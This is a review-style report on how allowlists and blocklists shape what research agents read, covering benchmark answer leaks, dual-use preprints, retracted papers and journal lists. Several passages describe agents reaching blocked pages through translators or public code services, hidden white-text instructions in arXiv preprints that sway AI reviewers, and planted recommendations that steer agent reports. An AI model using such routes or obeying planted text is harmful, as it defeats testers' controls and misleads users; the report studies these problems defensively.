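Wang and colleagues looked for leaks beyond Hugging Face. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source agent, on six medical benchmarks and distinguished three levels of leakage. At the mildest level, a search returns a web address that appears to lead to a copy of the test. At the second, the agent opens a page with the question's wording or source passage but no answer. At the most serious level, the page has both the question and the answer.

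The team used a list of patterns to detect suspicious addresses. Some patterns match sites, such as GitHub, the flashcard site Quizlet and the document-sharing site Scribd. Others match benchmark names, and a few match ordinary words such as `quiz`, `question` and `test`.

The ordinary words can catch sites that nobody thought to name. In one run, the agent took an answer from Chegg, a homework site the blocklist doesn't name. The word `question` may well have caught it, since many Chegg addresses contain "questions-and-answers". But if the patterns match any part of an address, `test` will also catch pages about blood tests and testosterone.

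For the opened pages, a language model judged whether the text contained both the question and its answer. The team's counts show how often a matching address went with a real leak:

| Benchmark | Questions | Questions with a matching address | Questions with the answer on an opened page | Leaks as a share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 1,556 | 507 | 32.6% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 544 | 162 | 42 | 25.9% |
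| Medbullets | 298 | 95 | 9 | 9.5% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 401 | 34 | 8.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 149 | 72 | 3 | 4.2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 994 | 23 | 2.3% |
| All six | 6,803 | 3,280 | 618 | 18.8% |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and many websites reproduce them. The agent opened a page with the answer for about a third of the flagged MedMCQA questions. For MedXpertQA, which is newer, it did so for one in 43 flagged questions.

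If a developer had used these patterns as a blocklist, the agent would have lost search results on about three MedMCQA questions per leak prevented, which may be acceptable in a test. On MedXpertQA, it would have lost results on 43 questions per leak prevented, and many of the lost pages could have been useful medical sources.

These shares probably understate how often the patterns flagged a real leak. The agent doesn't open every result, so some of the flagged pages it skipped may have contained the answer. The judge also detected only 83% of the leaks in a hand-checked sample of Medbullets questions. If that rate holds elsewhere, correcting for the missed leaks would raise the counts by about a fifth. Nobody checked the skipped pages, so the correction for those could be much larger.

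A matching address alone did not reliably show that the agent had benefited. Accuracy on flagged questions was higher than on the others in four benchmarks and lower in two. Opening a page that contained the answer made a much clearer difference. On MedMCQA, the agent had the right answer in 19% of the turns in which it found such a page and in 79% of the turns that followed. Part of that increase comes from counting any turn without an answer as wrong.

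### Leaks the patterns missed

The table can't show how many leaks came from addresses that matched no pattern. Wang and colleagues looked for an answer only after a search had returned a matching address, and only on pages the agent opened. If the agent found an answer on an obscure forum and no search had returned a matching address, the question counted as clean. They acknowledge that their patterns miss some sites, so they may underestimate leakage.

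This is a serious gap for anyone choosing a blocklist. The table gives a rough idea of how many harmless pages the patterns would remove, but exposure depends on the leaks they miss:

exposure = leaked pages that match no pattern / all leaked pages

The study doesn't supply either number.

A smaller test in the same study suggests that the address patterns may have missed many pages. For commercial agents, the team compared the first 100 MedQA questions with the text of the pages each agent had visited, then checked the matches by hand. Gemini Deep Research had visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of the 100 questions, whereas the address patterns found such pages for only 2.7% of Tongyi's MedQA questions.

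The agents themselves may account for much of that difference. Step Deep Research, whose search tool is more oriented towards Chinese sources, had a leakage rate of only 9% under the same text check as Gemini. Applying that check to Tongyi's logs would show how much of the difference comes from the method and give the patterns' miss rate. The team has released its results, so other researchers could try this.

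Another agent, Valyu, appears to search curated sources such as PubMed. It had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions, but it did on PubMedQA, a benchmark based on PubMed abstracts, because the curated sources contained the answers. The paper gives the PubMedQA leakage rate as 78% in one place and 65 out of 100 in another.

### What testers put on their blocklists

In September 2026, Anthropic published its blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' abilities and risks. The blocklist has 73 entries. Nine are for Hugging Face's two official domains and seven mirrors, which serve the same content from other addresses. Another seven are alternative domains of one web archive.

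The list also includes a Google Translate domain and a service that converts web pages to plain text. An agent could otherwise use either to read a blocked page through an unblocked address. Any domain blocklist has this weakness, since one unlisted relay can give access to nearly every site on the list.

Other entries are for single pages, including a *Nature* article, posts on X, a PDF on a Cornell University site and part of the shopping site AliExpress. Few people would have thought of AliExpress in advance, so the testers probably added it after finding a leak there. Of the 73 entries, 33 include a path. A developer who copied the list into Anthropic's public fetch tool would lose those 33, because the tool compares only domains.

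Anthropic applies the list to both search and fetch. As with its public fetch tool, the model can't fetch addresses it makes up. Internal tests had shown that a model without this restriction could run code on public web services and use them to send requests anywhere on the web. Claude Opus 5 also reviews every transcript for leaks, and Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong. The review is a sensible backup for an incomplete list, but Anthropic doesn't say how many leaks it found.

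Hiding a scientific paper takes a surprisingly long list. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, asked agents to develop new methods for machine learning problems that five published papers had already tackled. To hide those papers, they blocked 160 addresses:

| Type of source | Addresses blocked |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 57 |
| Mirrors and archives | 31 |
| Official proceedings | 21 |
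| Authors' and project pages | 19 |
| GitHub | 16 |
| Academic aggregators | 16 |

This comes to 32 addresses per paper. At that rate, Exa's limit of 1,200 entries would be enough for about 37 papers. Blocking all of arXiv would take only one entry, but the agent would lose access to every other paper there. Garikaparthi and colleagues also restricted searches to pages published before the end of 2024. They don't report what got past the two filters, so their work doesn't show how well the blocklist works.

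Checking the text of each page avoids some of this effort. *Search2Skill* (2026) describes an agent whose fetch tool excludes Hugging Face and GitHub and also discards any page containing the original test question. The text check can catch a copy of the question on an unlisted site if the copy uses the same wording.

A blocklist that works for one agent may fail for another, because agents search differently. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, therefore treat leaks during a test as a property of each run, so testers have to check every run for them. They consider cutting off network access the main control for leaks from the web, but a research agent needs that access. They reject relying on an instruction not to look for the answers, because the test would then depend on whether the model obeys.

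### From test answers to hazardous content

Hazardous content differs from test answers in several ways, some of which would make it easier to block and others harder. The comparison below is inferred from the benchmark results, not measured.

A blocklist will probably let through a larger share of dangerous biology papers or planted text than of the material testers hide in a benchmark. Testers know exactly what they want to hide, so they can search for copies, add each one to the list and check the logs against the answer key. A developer worried about dual-use biology has no complete set of dangerous papers to start from, and experts may disagree about which papers belong in it. A developer worried about planted text knows even less, because an attacker may not have written the page yet.

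A blocklist will probably also miss more dangerous methods and false claims than benchmark questions, because their wording varies more. A test question is a fixed string, so a simple text search can find most copies. A dangerous method is just as useful when paraphrased, translated or put in a diagram, and an attacker can have a language model word each copy of a false claim differently. This variation makes pages harder to find and list beforehand, and leaks harder to spot in the logs afterwards.

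The number of copies may have the opposite effect. Students and developers have ordinary reasons to repost exam questions, whereas many sites would remove instructions for a weapon. If such instructions are on only a few sites, a short blocklist could catch most of them. This helps less with dual-use papers, which are legitimate publications and spread to archives and aggregators like any other paper. The argument doesn't apply to planted text, because the attacker can make as many copies as they like.

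A single page can give away a test answer, while a dangerous procedure may need information from several. Whether this helps the blocklist depends on how many pages contain each piece. Suppose a procedure has five pieces, and the blocklist lets through 40% of hazardous pages, each independently of the others. If each piece is on only one page, the chance that the agent can reach all five is

0.4^5 ≈ 0.01

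or 1%. If each piece is on five pages, the chance is

(1 − 0.6^5)^5 ≈ 0.67

or 67%. The second case is closer to textbook techniques, which many sources describe, and the first to a result that only one laboratory has published. A piece that looks harmless by itself is also unlikely to be on anyone's blocklist, which raises the chance in both cases.

The risk also depends on the agent's queries. An agent taking a test has the exact question, and a search that uses its wording is likely to find copies of it. So benchmark leakage rates probably overstate the risk for an ordinary question, such as the one about leaf fall. They are a better guide when a user is looking for dangerous information or an attacker has written a page to match likely queries.

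The same leak rate has different consequences depending on what leaks. A leak on 3% of questions changed a benchmark score by about half a point. A developer could tolerate that rate for false pages about a harmless subject, where a reader may notice the mistake, but perhaps not for detailed instructions that even one user could act on. Testers can also mark a leaked answer wrong after the run, but a developer can't take back information a user has already read.

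None of these benchmark studies measured how well a blocklist keeps out hazardous scientific content. The closest evidence on planted text comes from Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, who found that excluding pages anyone can edit stopped their attack. Their attack relied on such pages, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who sets up a new site. For dual-use content, Meng and Zhang measured keyword filters on prompts and training data, which is a different task from blocking websites.

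A direct test would need experts to choose a set of hazardous papers and someone to read every page the agent opened, even those whose addresses look harmless. The researchers could publish the miss rate, but they would have to be careful about sharing the blocklist, because a public list of the most dangerous papers would help people find them.

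## Hazards inside trusted scientific sources

An allowlist of scientific sites lets the agent read nearly everything those sites publish, including papers with dual-use content, retracted papers, and text that outsiders have added.

### Dual-use papers on a preprint server

Biologists post papers on the server bioRxiv before peer review, so most allowlists for biology would include it. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for dual-use content in 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025. A first search of titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents and related technical and policy terms left 2,361 preprints (4.5%).

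The team then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, based on their titles and abstracts. Nine criteria covered recognised categories of dual-use research, three covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and five covered how much practical detail the abstract gave. The model scored each preprint three times, and the team flagged the 232 that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

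If that rate held for all the preprints that passed the keyword search, the number flagged would be

0.232 × 2,361 ≈ 548

or about 1% of the whole set. This is an extrapolation, because the team didn't score the other 1,361, and the most recent preprints may not be typical. It also assumes that the 50,352 preprints without the keywords contain nothing to flag. If the model would flag even 1% of those, the total would nearly double. A random sample of 500 of them had an average score of only 0.02, which suggests that the keywords missed little, although a low average can hide a few high scores.

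A flag is weak evidence of danger. A preprint can score 3 on the dual-use criteria because its choice of experiment implies a concern, even if the abstract reports nothing alarming, and few preprints scored much above 3. One flagged study investigated how a bat coronavirus might spread to people, which is a legitimate public health question. Sharma and colleagues don't argue that the flagged preprints are dangerous or that their authors were careless.

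The result also depends heavily on which model does the scoring. A second OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the keyword-selected preprints an average of 0.19 across all criteria, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. Without a large-scale human check, it is unclear which model was closer to an expert's judgement.

GPT-4.1's scores also varied across its three runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between the runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the criteria, and none met the usual standard for reliable conclusions. Agreement was lowest for two of the criteria for practical detail, which matters a great deal for misuse. The paper also labels several criteria differently in its chart of scores and its table of agreement, so readers can't tell how reliable the scores for some categories are.

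Finally, the model read only titles and abstracts. An abstract can make a paper look safer than it is, because the sensitive detail is usually in the methods section. It can also make a paper look more dangerous than it is, if it mentions a worrying result that nobody could reproduce from the paper. The 1% is therefore better treated as a rough estimate of the share of preprints on sensitive subjects.

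### Why a domain list can't separate them

Every paper on bioRxiv has the same domain, and the rest of its address is mostly numbers unrelated to its subject. Allowing the domain admits the flagged preprints along with the rest, while blocking it excludes about 95 unflagged preprints for every flagged one, based on the extrapolated figures.

The developer could block each flagged preprint separately if the provider's filter accepts paths. The 548 entries would fit within Exa's limit of 1,200 but not OpenAI's limit of 100, and Anthropic's fetch step ignores paths. There may also be copies of each paper elsewhere. Garikaparthi and colleagues blocked 32 addresses for each paper they wanted to hide. At that rate, blocking 548 papers would take about 17,500 entries.

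Leaving preprint servers off the allowlist wouldn't solve the problem. Journals usually assess risk more thoroughly than bioRxiv does, but they also publish legitimate work on dangerous pathogens. The bat coronavirus study, for example, appeared in *PLoS Pathogens*.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that preprint servers let authors declare dual-use content by ticking a box. A search tool could then filter on that label instead of the domain, though it would miss papers whose authors left the box blank. They also suggest that journals keep abstracts open but show detailed methods only to verified researchers. An agent without that access could report what a study found but not how to repeat it. Until publishers adopt measures like these, a developer who wants bioRxiv without its dual-use papers has to screen the text of each page.

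### Restricting the most sensitive data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling some material before it reaches a public website. Their proposal covers newly created data that people could use to train biological AI models. It has five levels:

| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
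| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | Virus variants more dangerous than known natural ones | Users who pass screening beforehand |

At the top two levels, the data would stay in a secure computing environment. Researchers would send their code to the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing health records in England, already works similarly. An independent board would write the rules, which would bind both private and publicly funded laboratories. Scientists would have guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal.

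An agent would be unable to reach data held this way, whichever list the developer chose. But the proposal doesn't cover existing data or the papers that agents mostly read. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that their levels depend on the untested assumption that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain the matching ability. Some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will spread, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels would protect.

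Supporters of open science object that restrictions slow useful research and may not stop anyone. Several speakers made this case at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University blamed gaps in knowledge about H5N1 bird flu partly on how hard it has been to study. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv thought restrictions are sometimes necessary but usually futile, because science moves so fast that they only delay the spread of information. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology pointed out that a model released without some of its data is less useful for developing countermeasures, but a malicious user could still retrain it on other data.

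Bloomfield and colleagues partly answer these objections by leaving nearly all data open and lifting restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak. Gronvall's example is harder to answer because scientists need to study a virus before the outbreak. But Sigurðsson's experience at arXiv gives the proposal some support. Sigurðsson warned that material stays available forever once it is online and that removing it can draw attention to it, which would mean that the only good time to restrict data is before anyone posts it.

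### Retracted papers

Journals usually leave a retracted paper online with a notice, so it stays on an approved domain. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested in mid-2025 how nine free AI tools handled the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. For each paper, the team asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the paper had been retracted and why.

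| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers included in overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools in the table are built for research and are the most like an agent with an allowlist. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them use databases that don't regularly update from sources such as PubMed. The team tested OpenEvidence separately on the medical papers it covered. It did well on overviews but was poor at recognising retractions.

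With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. The overview column also makes weak search tools look better than they are, because a tool that never finds a retracted paper can't include it. For example, *AI misuse of retracted literature* put 93 questions based on retracted stem cell papers to three chatbots and found that ChatGPT relied on retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at finding the article behind each question, so DeepSeek's low figure may reflect poor retrieval more than caution.

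Better retraction data can prevent many citations of retracted papers without any change to the list of sources. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted medical imaging papers (*AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers*, 2025). Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch, which maintains its database by hand. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited only five of the retracted papers.

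A developer can get similar data free from OpenAlex. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex held 397 of them and flagged 392 as retracted. A program could check each paper against the index before passing it to the model, though it might still miss a copy at another address. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) points out that scholars also come across retracted work in archived versions from before the retraction and on Wikipedia pages that rely on it.

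Papers that cite retracted work are harder to deal with, because they carry no flag. Of the 400 retracted papers in the sample, 53% were cited at least once by a work published a year or more after the retraction. The team could confirm how the citing work had used the retracted paper in only 24 cases. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. These cases are too few to give a general rate, but they show how a retracted finding can reach an agent through a paper that has not been retracted.

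Searching the open web may reveal retractions that an allowlist would miss. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay describes testing eight academic search tools on a well-publicised retracted paper about mentorship. Several flagged the retraction, including web-based deep research tools. This was an easy test because news sites and blogs discuss the case. But an allowlist of journals would exclude those discussions, along with critiques on PubPeer, a site where scientists comment on published papers. Developers could add Retraction Watch and PubPeer to an allowlist, though PubPeer's comments are user-contributed.

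### Wrong papers that nobody has retracted

A retraction check can't catch a bad paper that nobody has detected. Some of these papers come from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers to researchers who need publications. Chauhan (2026) notes in *Dead Science Walking* that paper mills can operate at scale. It is hard to measure how often agents cite paper-mill papers, because the fakes that matter most are those nobody has identified.

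AI may also make fabricated papers easier to produce and harder to catch. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment called BadScientist, in which an AI agent wrote papers without doing any real experiments and AI reviewers still assessed some of them favourably. A journal that relied on such reviewers could let fabricated papers onto an approved domain.

Honest papers can mislead an agent too. Chauhan's main concern is publication bias, and Chauhan measures its effect with a "null result gap":

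gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that hold up

For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at about 92%. When researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, about 36% replicated, so the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan then argues that an AI system widens the gap when it retrieves papers, writes about them and evaluates the result, and multiplies three factors to estimate the total effect:

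1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

These factors are rough guesses based on related research, and nobody measured them on a working agent. The 2.18 is therefore much weaker evidence than the 0.56, though the 0.56 also depends on which studies the researchers chose to repeat.

Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. Many early papers supported it, but a large study across several laboratories found little evidence for it. An agent that retrieved only the early papers could recommend ways to improve self-control based on an effect that may not exist. An allowlist of good journals wouldn't prevent this, because good journals published the early papers.

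A single wrong document can outweigh several right ones. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave agents 100 questions and two separate sets of records from which they could work out the answers. It then left everything in place and added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer outright.

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% |
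| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% |

Agents that adopted the false answer tended to search less and read fewer records. Some had already retrieved records that disproved it. Telling the agents to verify their answers helped only partly.

The test is harder than most scientific searches. Its documents imitate business records, and no true document states the answer in one place, whereas a scientific paper usually gives its main finding in the abstract. The results are more relevant when an agent has to combine several sources to reach an answer. For the question about street lamps, it needs a field study and separate temperature data. A false review article that stated an answer outright could lead it to skip that work.

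Good sources don't guarantee a good report either. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, compared 761,495 citations by ten AI models with the cited pages and judged that 30.6% misrepresented the page. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable kind of source in only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the source in 42.3%. An allowlist could do little to reduce the first figure and would not directly reduce the second. Another language model made these judgements, though they agreed well with people's judgements on a sample.

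### Instructions hidden in preprints

In July 2025, an audit found 18 arXiv preprints with hidden instructions to AI systems, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. The authors typically wrote them in white or microscopic text, which people don't notice but software can extract with the rest of the paper. The instructions asked AI reviewers for favourable assessments or particular comments.

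Eighteen papers with hidden instructions is a tiny number for a server that receives about 20,000 papers a month, although an audit can count only the cases it finds. The authors wrote these instructions to influence reviewers rather than research agents, but an agent that obeyed them might present a weak paper as a strong one. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) warns that the risk extends to any automated system that processes scholarly texts.

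That paper reports a success rate of 98.6% for hidden instructions across several models, and says they can raise review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In more recent evaluations, some AI reviewers remained highly vulnerable while others were much more resistant, so the 98.6% figure is a poor guide to any particular agent. These results also don't show how an agent would respond when summarising a paper rather than scoring it.

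A program could remove white or microscopic text before the model reads the paper, but this wouldn't help against ordinary wording chosen to appeal to a model. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes tests in which rephrasing an abstract without changing its meaning raised AI reviewers' scores.

### Pages on reputable sites that anyone can edit

Zhang and colleagues measured how much agents rely on Reddit, Wikipedia and other sites with user-contributed content. They asked the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, mostly consumer matters such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Sites with user-contributed content supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved. They made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's.

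The team then simulated an attack on the open-source agents. They used software to add a short recommendation for an invented product or service to one page as the agent received it, leaving the real websites unchanged. The invented name appeared in 22% to 37% of all reports, depending on the agent, and in 38% to 51% of reports from runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page.

Subjects with good official sources may be safer. On the two topics about supplements for muscle and weight loss, the agents seldom returned to the same editable pages, so they hardly ever saw the altered page. But the team also tried 460 questions, adapted from online communities, about substances with little or no authoritative evidence. One agent recommended an invented compound in 10% of its reports. Moderators of a real supplements forum had already noticed attempts at this kind of manipulation and changed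 their rules.

Excluding these sites seems to do little harm. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them for one agent, the agent retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and didn't search further to replace the missing pages. The quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes, so it may not capture the loss of useful first-hand advice. The loss could be larger for a scientist who needs help with a software fault that is discussed only on a forum.

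An allowlist of publishers leaves out these eight sites by default. The problem returns when a developer approves a site with both reviewed and unreviewed material, such as a journal that accepts comments or an archive that accepts uploads. A site's good reputation doesn't ensure that anyone has checked a given page. Zhang and colleagues cite the case of a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed for more than a decade.

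Planted text is also hard to recognise. The team tested three standard detectors of unnatural wording, and all did only modestly better than chance. The planted text read more smoothly than genuine posts, so a filter that removed awkward text would have kept the planted text and discarded real comments.

### Harmless papers in combination

A developer writing an allowlist or blocklist judges each source separately, but some dangerous knowledge may emerge only when someone combines several papers that are harmless on their own. Research agents could plausibly make this easier.

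The exposure measure doesn't capture this risk. If none of the papers is hazardous by itself, none counts as a hazardous page, and exposure is 0% even when the agent can read them all. A blocklist could prevent the combination only by blocking papers that nobody has a reason to block, and an allowlist could prevent it only if it happened to omit one of them.

Sharma and colleagues describe how open papers could lead to harm in three steps: preprints contain technical detail, language models explain or adapt it for people with little expertise, and commercial laboratory services help those people act on it. Their study tested only the first step, and they say it doesn't validate the other two, so it can't show whether an agent that combines papers adds any risk.

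An example from chemistry suggests that harmless material can yield something dangerous. At the National Academies workshop, Sean Ekins described how a small company used its drug discovery model, which relied on public data, to design molecules resembling known toxins. The company did this to reveal the risk, and people with malicious aims later contacted Ekins about using the technology. The software was a specialised design tool, so the case is weak evidence of what an agent could achieve by reading papers.

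There are also reasons to expect the added risk to be small. Stuart argued at the same workshop that a design on a computer is only a hypothesis until someone makes and tests it, which takes a laboratory and considerable skill. Gronvall added that scientists still know too little to predict reliably which changes would make a virus more lethal. An agent can't find an answer in the literature if nobody has discovered it. But Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center noted that language models already help with both laboratory work and design, and that a design tool doesn't need to be perfectly accurate to be useful. Laboratory work may therefore become less of a barrier.

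Screening pages more carefully wouldn't solve the problem, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. An agent that opens 30 pages has

30 × 29 / 2 = 435

possible pairs to check, and 4,060 possible groups of three. It is more practical to check the final report, which contains only the combinations the agent actually made. Even that could fail if a user asked for each part in a separate conversation and joined them by hand.

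Researchers could test whether agents add risk by giving two groups the same individually harmless papers, then giving one group an agent and the other an ordinary search engine. Experts would judge how far each group got towards completing a safe stand-in for a dangerous procedure. If the group with the agent got much further, the difference would come from combining the papers, since both groups had the same ones.

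## The work of choosing and maintaining sources

People have to write both kinds of list and keep them up to date. Scholarly publishing is the best guide to how much work this takes, because librarians, companies and governments have kept allowlists and blocklists of journals for about two decades. The work has six steps:

| Step | Allowlist | Blocklist |
|---|---|---|
| Choose criteria | What makes a source good enough | What makes a source bad enough |
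| Find candidates | Known databases and publishers, plus any that apply | Bad sites, whose owners won't come forward |
| Judge each one | Every source the agent should reach | Only suspect sources |
| Handle requests and appeals | From users who need a missing source and owners who want to be added | From users and owners who think a block is a mistake |
| Review old entries | Approved sites can get worse or change hands | Blocked sites can improve or move to a new domain |
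| Remove entries | Sites that no longer meet the criteria | Sites blocked by mistake or since reformed |

The maintainers of a blocklist avoid the biggest job, which is judging all the good sources. But they have a harder time finding candidates, because they don't receive applications from editors as the maintainers of an allowlist do.

### An allowlist of journals

The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) indexes journals that anyone can read for free. *DOAJ's Role in Supporting Trust in Scholarly Journals* (Shen and Ball, 2024) describes how it became an allowlist. DOAJ opened in 2003 as a list of existing open-access journals, with 330 titles. By 2013 it had 10,000, and it was letting in predatory journals, which charge authors a fee but skip the quality checks they promise. DOAJ wrote stricter criteria, asked every journal to reapply, and in 2016 removed about 3,300 that hadn't reapplied.

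A journal must now give details of its peer review, editorial board, copyright and licensing. One team checks the application, an editor or trained volunteer reviews the journal, and a managing editor makes the final decision. Rejected journals can appeal to a committee. The figures below come from DOAJ's *Annual Highlights 2023*, DOAJ's *Annual Highlights* (2025), Shen and Ball, and a talk by DOAJ's managing director, Ball (2026), in *Collective action to sustain open infrastructure*.

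| Year | Applications | Accepted | Editorial staff | Volunteer editors | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,926 | 24% | 12 | 114 | 409 |
| 2024 | 8,298 | 22.9% | 13 | 113 | 473 |
| 2025 | Almost 8,900 | About 25% | 14 | Over 100 | 401 |

Judith Barnsby, head of editorial at the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), says it takes about three months to process a journal's application, down from more than a year in some cases (Colangelo, Schultz and Carvalho do Amaral, 2025, *Judith Barnsby*). She says the process is still very manual and that DOAJ has kept up mostly by adding people.

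DOAJ investigates journals that look suspicious. In 2025 these investigations took just over 730 hours, or about 1.8 hours each, and 71% ended with DOAJ excluding the journal or publisher for one to three years. A developer who examined 100 hosts that carefully would need about 180 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. Most hosts on a first list would be well known and need much less time, but a large host can carry hundreds of journals.

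DOAJ also re-reviewed the 3,000 journals that had been in the index longest. With about 22,800 journals, a full cycle at that rate would take

22,800 / 3,000 ≈ 7.6 years

so a journal whose standards slipped soon after its review could stay on the list for years unless someone complained.

Removing a journal can also be a mistake. Barnsby recalls one that DOAJ dropped because it was publishing many papers quickly and had sharply raised its fees. People who knew the journal said that it wasn't predatory and that its editors had received more submissions than they could handle. Publishers also dispute some removals. In *What's Going On with DOAJ*, the Informing Science Institute complains that DOAJ removed its journals and then rejected them again for reasons outside the published criteria. This is only the publisher's account, but it suggests how much correspondence a list can generate.

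### What the rejections were for

DOAJ has rejected more journals than it lists. *Reasons journals are not found in DOAJ* (Frantsvåg, 2026) analysed 50,367 rejections from 2014 to 2025. Excluding duplicates, bogus applications and journals that were later accepted, there were 25,050 rejected journals, compared with 22,640 in the index.

Most of the recorded problems concerned paperwork. Frantsvåg searched the reviewers' notes for key phrases and found 9,580 applications with missing, unclear or contradictory copyright information. Another 9,390 had web addresses that didn't lead to the required information, and 6,909 had problems with the ISSN, a journal's identifying number. Reviewers mentioned weak peer review in only 841 notes and called the journal or publisher predatory in 722, although DOAJ had already barred another 3,198 applicants. These counts are rough, since a phrase search can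 pick up notes in which a reviewer mentioned a topic without describing a problem.

A developer who uses DOAJ as an allowlist avoids the work of judging journals but accepts criteria that someone else chose for another purpose. For example, an unclear copyright notice is a good reason to keep a journal out of an index of open-access journals, but it is weak evidence about whether the journal's papers are correct.

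### Blocklists of journals

Jeffrey Beall, an American librarian, started the best-known blocklist of predatory journals in 2008. He took it down in 2017, probably because publishers on it had sued, according to *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing* (Strinzel, Severin and colleagues, 2019). An anonymous academic now maintains a copy. Beall's list names publishers as well as individual journals, so one entry can cover all of a publisher's journals.

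The company Cabells sells access to a blocklist and an allowlist. At the end of 2018, its blocklist had 10,671 journals and used 63 criteria. Journals could join its allowlist only by invitation, and at least three trained reviewers evaluated each journal, according to *Cabells Scholarly Analytics*.

Blocklists tend to be less open about their upkeep than DOAJ. Kakamad, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Predatory publishing lists*, reviewed ten lists of predatory journals. Six didn't state how often they were updated, and at least eight had no clear rule for removing a journal. Four named Beall's list as their main source, so a mistake by Beall could have spread to them. Some of the reviewers belong to the organisation behind one of the ten lists, the only one they found to be updated daily.

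The choice of blocklist can greatly affect how many journals are flagged. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* describes a Flemish register of publications that checked its journals against Beall's list for several years and then switched to Cabells'. The number of matching journals fell from 185 to 65. The two checks covered ten-year periods that differed by only one year at each end, so most of the drop probably came from the switch.

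*Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (Florath, 2026) found similar disagreement among nine lists. Florath's software combines these lists with other evidence to judge each journal. Florath left out one list at a time and measured the share of that list's matches that the software still judged predatory. The share ranged from 98.0% for one list to zero for three small ones. Even the 98.0% figure may overstate how reliable that list is, because lists that copy from Beall will agree with each other.

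This work may bring little benefit in some fields. Florath found that only 0.068% of 8.7 million references in arXiv papers from 2025 matched any predatory list. However, over half of those papers were in computer science, and authors choose their citations more carefully than a search engine filters its results, so an agent could come across predatory journals more often.

### Journals on both kinds of list

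Strinzel and colleagues compared two blocklists, Beall's and Cabells', with two allowlists, DOAJ and Cabells' own. They found 72 journals and 42 publishers on at least one blocklist and at least one allowlist. Frontiers Media, a large open-access publisher, was on both Beall's list and DOAJ.

Part of this overlap came from mistakes in Cabells' blocklist. Cabells later told the team about them, and the corrected version had 347 fewer journals. *Correction for Strinzel et al.* (2022) repeats the comparison with the corrected list and reports that the overlap fell to 61 journals and 37 publishers. Of the 37 journals that had been on both DOAJ and Cabells' blocklist, Cabells had listed 11 by mistake.

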